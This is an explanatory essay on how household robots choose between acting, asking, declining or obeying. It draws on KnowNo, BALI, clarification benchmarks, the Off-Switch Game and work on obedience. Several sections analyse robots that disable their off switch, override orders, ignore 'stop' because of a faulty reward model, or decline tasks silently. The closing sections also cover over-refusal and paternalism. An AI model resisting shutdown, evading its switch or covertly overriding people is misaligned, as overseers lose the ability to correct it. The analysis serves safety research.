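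Its makers could start to separate these explanations by asking the robot, before each job, which rooms it may enter. If it gives the wrong answer, it has misunderstood the limit. If it answers correctly but still goes into the study, they could compare jobs in which going there improves its score with jobs in which it doesn't. A robot that loses track of limits should enter the study about equally often in both. If it goes in mainly when doing so improves its score, explaining the rule again won't fix the problem.

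## Acting on a guess, asking, or declining

Even a robot built only to do what a person wants often has to choose what to do before her wishes are clear. It can act on its best guess, ask her, or decline the task. The best choice depends on how certain the guess is, how bad a mistake would be, and how much a question would inconvenience her.

### When a question is worth its cost

After the woman's nod towards the counter, the robot was 65% sure that she meant the pan. Suppose the right action is worth 10 and a wrong one −5. Acting at once is then worth

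0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × (−5) = 4.75

If she always answers correctly, asking leads to the right action but carries a penalty c for the interruption and delay, so it is worth 10 − c. When nothing is urgent, c might be 1, which makes asking worth 9, so the robot should ask. When the foam has reached the rim, the delay might raise c to 6, which makes asking worth only 4, so the robot should go straight to the pan.

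For any level of confidence p, acting is worth 15p − 5. This is more than 10 − c only if

p > 1 − c/15

The robot therefore needs to be more than 93% sure when c is 1, but only 60% sure when c is 6. The 15 is the difference in value between the right action and the wrong one, so the robot needs to be surer when a mistake would be worse. Suppose she asks the robot to throw out "that old stuff in the jar", which could be spoilt batter or the sourdough starter she has kept going for years. If throwing out the starter has a value of −50, the difference is 60, and the robot needs to be 90% sure the jar holds batter even when c is 6. If she has gone out and can't answer, the robot can decline. Leaving the jar alone has a value of 0, so the robot should do that unless it is at least 83% sure the jar holds batter.

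Small details can change a close decision. If the robot also accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants done with the pan, its confidence falls to about 58% and acting is worth only 3.8, so asking is slightly better even when c is 6. The robot can also lower c by walking towards the counter while it asks "The pan?"

### KnowNo: asking when two options pass

This calculation needs a probability that the robot can rely on, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tried to solve this with a system called KnowNo, which checks a model's confidence against cases with known answers. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works in four steps:

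1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes four possible next steps, A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
3. Before using the robot, the researchers do the same for about 400 practice cases and note how the right option scored in each. For a target of 85%, they choose a threshold that the right option reached in slightly more than 85% of these cases.
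4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If there is only one, the robot carries it out. If there are more, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the scores in the kitchen are 65% for the pan, 26% for the phone and 10% for the jar. With a threshold of 20%, the pan and the phone both pass, so the robot asks. With a threshold of 30%, only the pan passes, and the robot takes it off the heat. The threshold is low when the model has often given right answers low scores, because the robot should then keep more options open.

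If the designer sets a target of 85%, the method guarantees that the robot will do at least 85% of new tasks correctly, apart from a 1% chance that the practice cases were unrepresentative. This holds even with a poor language model, because the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the system still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the researchers' main model.

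The guarantee no longer holds if new tasks differ from the practice cases, so a threshold set in an office kitchen may not work in a home. It also depends on people answering correctly, the description of the scene being accurate and the robot being physically able to do what it has chosen. In trials with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo arrived at a right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The 85% is also an average, so a robot could reach it by handling every easy request well while getting most of the dangerous ones wrong.

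KnowNo also doesn't account for the delay and bother a question can cause. If the pan and the phone both passed, the robot would ask even with the foam at the rim. When Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort toy food by a simulated person's tastes, it needed help at least once in 92% of trials. Its plans were right 76% of the time, compared with 41% without help, but few people would want to answer questions that often.

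### BALI: asking when uncertainty outweighs the interruption

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes BALI, a system that penalizes the robot for interrupting and needs no list of possible goals in advance. Suppose a person says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts cooking. After each of her actions, a language model revises a list of dishes she might be making and scores how well each fits what she has said and done. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and picks the action that best suits the likely dishes.

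The robot asks a question when

−Σ p log p > cost of interrupting × log n

where p is the probability of each dish and n is the number of dishes. The left side, called entropy, measures how uncertain the robot is. It is 0 when one dish is certain, and reaches log n when all are equally likely. With the probabilities for the pan, the phone and the jar, entropy is about 78% of its maximum, so the robot would ask if the cost of interrupting were below 0.78. This cost is high just after a question, then falls steadily to a minimum and stays there until the robot asks again, which keeps it from pestering her. To choose a question, BALI estimates how much each would reduce the entropy on average. "Do you want red or white sauce?" is useful if the likely dishes divide fairly evenly between the two.

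Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions in which the person made one of 30 recipes, but the robot didn't know which recipes were possible. The table shows averages, and a mistake is a step the recipe didn't need. Recipes took about 23 steps.

| Method | Mistakes per session | Time that the robot's first guess was right |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56% |
| The person's actions alone | 11.8 | 50% |
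| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 79% |

The robot asked about two questions per session. The questions helped it identify the dish much more than they reduced its mistakes. Combining words with actions had already eliminated most of those mistakes. When Ghose and colleagues also gave the robot the list of recipes and many ways to make each one, asking questions eliminated its mistakes.

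The simulated people never made a mistake or changed their minds, and they took strict turns with the robot. Only three trials used real people, who all belonged to the research group but weren't involved in the project, and they had to say their actions aloud. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step. BALI's rule also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. If the robot were equally unsure in both cases, it would be as ready to ask about two spoons as about two jars, one of which held a sourdough starter.

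### Whether current models ask when they should

KnowNo and BALI each use a separate rule to decide when to ask. Without such a rule, models that plan for robots seldom ask. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models 6,069 instructions with photographs of the scene. Each instruction was impossible, unclear or based on a mistake, so the robot should have held back or asked. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back or asked 39.0% of the time. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed to plan for robots, did so 16.5% of the time.

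The models held back from acting in 41.3% of cases when the object wasn't there, but in only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. When GPT-5.4 wrongly went ahead, it most often just picked one of the possible objects. Letting it reason longer made it hold back less often. Yeke and colleagues suspect the extra reasoning goes into finding a plausible plan.

The 2.6% probably overstates the problem. One of the test instructions is to move "the wooden block" to the edge of a table with several blocks on it. A speaker who doesn't say which block may not care, in which case picking one is better than asking. The result is more worrying when the robot has to choose between two bowls and only one is safe to microwave.

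Simply telling the models that they may hold back, and showing them examples, raised the rate to 93.6% for the Google model and 88.6% for a small version of GPT-5.4. But holding back was the right response to every instruction in the test, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone made language models ask about every query, or ask questions too vague to be useful.

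A fair test therefore has to include clear instructions as well. *CLEAT* (2026) trained a model that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, clear ones included. Other methods that asked about as often differed widely in how well they judged. Models from different developers also err in different directions. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. (Another language model made these judgements.)

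Asking can help a great deal. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that when the goal is unclear, agents would succeed about 15 percentage points more often if their questions were answered. *AmbiBench* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. One agent that couldn't ask questions completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions but none with ambiguous ones. Weaker agents that could ask did better on the ambiguous tasks.

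*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also tested software agents, but gave them first-person video, such as smart glasses might record, which is closer to what a robot in a kitchen would see. The agents had to carry out requests on simulated websites, such as buying more of what the wearer was using. In 28 tasks, the request could have referred to several things in view, and a question would have settled which. GPT-6.1 Terra, the best model, completed 23 of these, compared with all 28 when written instructions named the target. The score doesn't show how well the model judged when to ask, because an agent that guessed correctly got full credit.

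### Why a robot might let someone stop it

A question is useful only if the robot accepts the answer, including "stop". A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its own off switch, since it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show that a robot that is uncertain about what the person wants can have a reason to leave the switch working.

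In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. In the kitchen, acting at once is worth 4.75 and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the woman lets it carry on when it is heading for the right thing and stops it when it isn't, so waiting is worth

0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 = 6.5

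The gain of 1.75 comes from the mistakes she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the robot thinks its plan might be either good or bad for her. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about her wishes and would have no reason to wait.

People sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose the woman stops a good action, or allows a bad one, with probability e. Waiting is then worth 6.5 − 8.25e, which beats acting at once only if she errs less than about 21% of the time. If the robot were 95% sure of the pan, waiting would be better only if she erred less than about 2.6% of the time. The surer the robot is, the less it has to gain from her judgement. The researchers give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where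 it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because it would then be too unsure to propose anything useful. The game also leaves out other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another way to learn what she wanted might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

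Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any pattern of beliefs and human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, still find that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is unsure what the person wants. They also study the case where sending a message has a downside for her.

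### When inferring beats obeying

Orders raise a similar problem, because people sometimes order the wrong thing. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats each order as evidence of what the person wants and then does what seems best for her.

Suppose the woman names the thing she wants 88% of the time and otherwise misspeaks. The foam is rising, so the robot is already 95% sure that she wants the pan dealt with. She says "the phone". By Bayes' rule, the probability of the pan falls only to

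(0.95 × 0.12) / (0.95 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.88) = 72%

and the robot should deal with the pan. If it had started at 80%, the probability would have fallen to 35%, and it should have obeyed.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that infers what a person wants does at least as well on average as one that simply obeys her, provided its model of her is correct. The two do equally well only if she always gives the best order. The drawback is that the inferring robot obeys less as it learns more, and eventually follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway.

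The model is unlikely to be correct, though, and some mistakes are worse than others. In simulations, a robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model left out something the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, the woman may say "the phone" because she is expecting a call from the hospital. If the robot's model covers mess and noise but not who might be calling, the robot will mistake her order for a slip of the tongue.

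Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect this. At first the robot obeys every order, for ten orders in their simulations, while it works out what it would otherwise have done. If the model is adequate, the action chosen using one common method of inference should almost always match a person's first order. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now.

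### When a wrong model removes the reason to stop

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot's reason to accept being stopped disappears just when people most need to stop it. People need an off switch in case something has gone wrong with the robot, and the fault may be in its model of what they want.

In Carey's game, the robot doesn't know which of two possible sets of wishes the person has. There is also a 10% chance that its programmers have put a plus where there should be a minus in its reward function. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, the faulty robot does something worth −50 to the person. That lowers her average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases together can add, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

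Adding an off switch doesn't help. The robot is unsure what she wants, but its faulty function rates going ahead as better whatever she wants. Her order to stop therefore can't change its decision, and it attributes the order to human error. The same could happen in the kitchen if the robot considered only whether she wanted the pan or the phone. If she shouted "Stop!" because the cat was under its feet, neither possibility would give it a reason to stop.

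Carey compares this with a robot hard-coded to stop when told to. A person can let this robot do something modest, worth 1, when it works properly, and switch it off, for a value of 0, when it doesn't. The average is 0.9. Only one small part of the program has to work, rather than the whole model of her wishes. This is only a partial answer, because a faulty robot has a reason to avoid situations in which the switch works, if it can.

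*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether such disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey does. It could be either, depending on the order. When the woman tells the robot to do something, she may misspeak, and the robot can often do better by considering what she wants. When she tells it to stop, obeying usually does little harm and may be the only protection against a fault that nobody has found. A household robot could therefore infer what she wants from most orders but follow "stop" as a fixed rule. The rule would need to allow for some safe shutdown steps, since a robot carrying boiling water should put it down before switching off.

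### Doing too little and presuming too much

When a robot does only what it was told, it leaves work undone, which is easier for people to correct than the unwanted things it does when it presumes too much. If a woman says "Clear the table" and the robot leaves the crumbs, she can see them and tell it to wipe the table. If it also throws away an envelope with a phone number on the back, she may not notice for weeks. By then she can't get the number back, and the robot has had no sign that it did anything wrong.

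So the robot has reason to act freely on a guess when she can see and undo the result, and to ask first when she can't. Software agents don't reliably do this. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which agents given incomplete requests tended to invent the missing details instead of asking for them.

A robot can also fail people by doing too little, such as by waiting for exact instructions while a pan boils over. If it asks about everything, it makes more work for them. Fewer questions can be enough if they are well chosen. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model for software tasks learned to ask questions that were relevant and that users could answer. It matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

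### Wanting to be obeyed

A person may also want the robot to follow her words even when it is right that she would be happier with something else. Suppose she asks for two sugars in her tea, and the robot is 90% sure she would enjoy it more with one. If it puts in one without telling her, it has probably improved her tea, but it has also taken the decision away from her. This is the objection to *paternalism*, or overriding someone's choices for her own good.

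The theory can partly accommodate this. Suppose the better cup is worth 2 and the other 0. Overriding her is then worth 1.8 on average and obeying her 0.2. If being obeyed is itself worth 2 to her, obeying is worth 2.2, and the robot should put in both sugars. A robot whose model leaves out the value of being obeyed is missing something she cares about, and this same mistake makes an inferring robot too disobedient.

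A critic could reply that her right to decide about her own tea doesn't depend on how much she enjoys deciding. A robot that obeys only because it has calculated that she likes to be obeyed still has the final say, and it would override her if its calculation changed. This objection is strong when the choice mainly affects her. The robot can still tell her what it knows, for example that the milk has gone off, and leave the choice to her.

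It is weaker when other people could get hurt or when she may not be able to judge the risk. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) considers a care home where a resident with a mental condition asks a robot for a knife in the dining room. The robot should respect her autonomy, but it also has to keep everyone there safe. Where it can, it should suggest an alternative, such as offering to cut up her food.

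If a robot declines a request, it should say so. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, quote an old joke about a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and it answers "OK, boss". Twenty minutes later it explains that it had intended to fetch the beer but decided to do something else. An open refusal would have let the owner argue, or get up and fetch the beer. Slavkovik and colleagues add that machines are sometimes wrong to refuse, and that people shouldn't have to accept wrongful refusals.

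### When two people signal different things

Suppose the woman nods at the pan, and her husband, standing by the hob, shakes his head at the robot. They may want the same thing but know different facts. If he has just turned off the heat, his head-shake is evidence that nobody needs to move the pan, and the robot can use Bayes' rule to combine it with her nod.

A robot may be serving two people who want different things, such as a woman who wants the window shut and a man who wants it open. It can't fairly compare how much each of them cares, because a strong wish and a habit of acting reliably on wishes can't be told apart in the choice formula. If he shows what he wants every time and she does so only sometimes, the robot may conclude that he cares more and give him his way. Unless one of them has the authority to decide, the robot should tell them that they disagree and let them settle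 it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that the off-switch game could be extended to a second person, but they don't analyse that case. Suppose the couple want the same thing, and each independently makes the wrong choice about stopping the robot 10% of the time. With the kitchen numbers, the table shows how much waiting for them is worth when the robot is 65% sure.

| Who can stop the robot | A wrong action is worth −5 | A wrong action is worth −50 |
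|---|---|---|
| One person | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Either of two people | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Two people, only if they agree | 6.1 | 3.1 |

When two people are directing a robot and mistakes would do little harm, the robot should stop only if both tell it to, because letting either person stop it would block too many good actions. If mistakes would be serious, one "stop" should be enough, even if the other person is waving the robot on.
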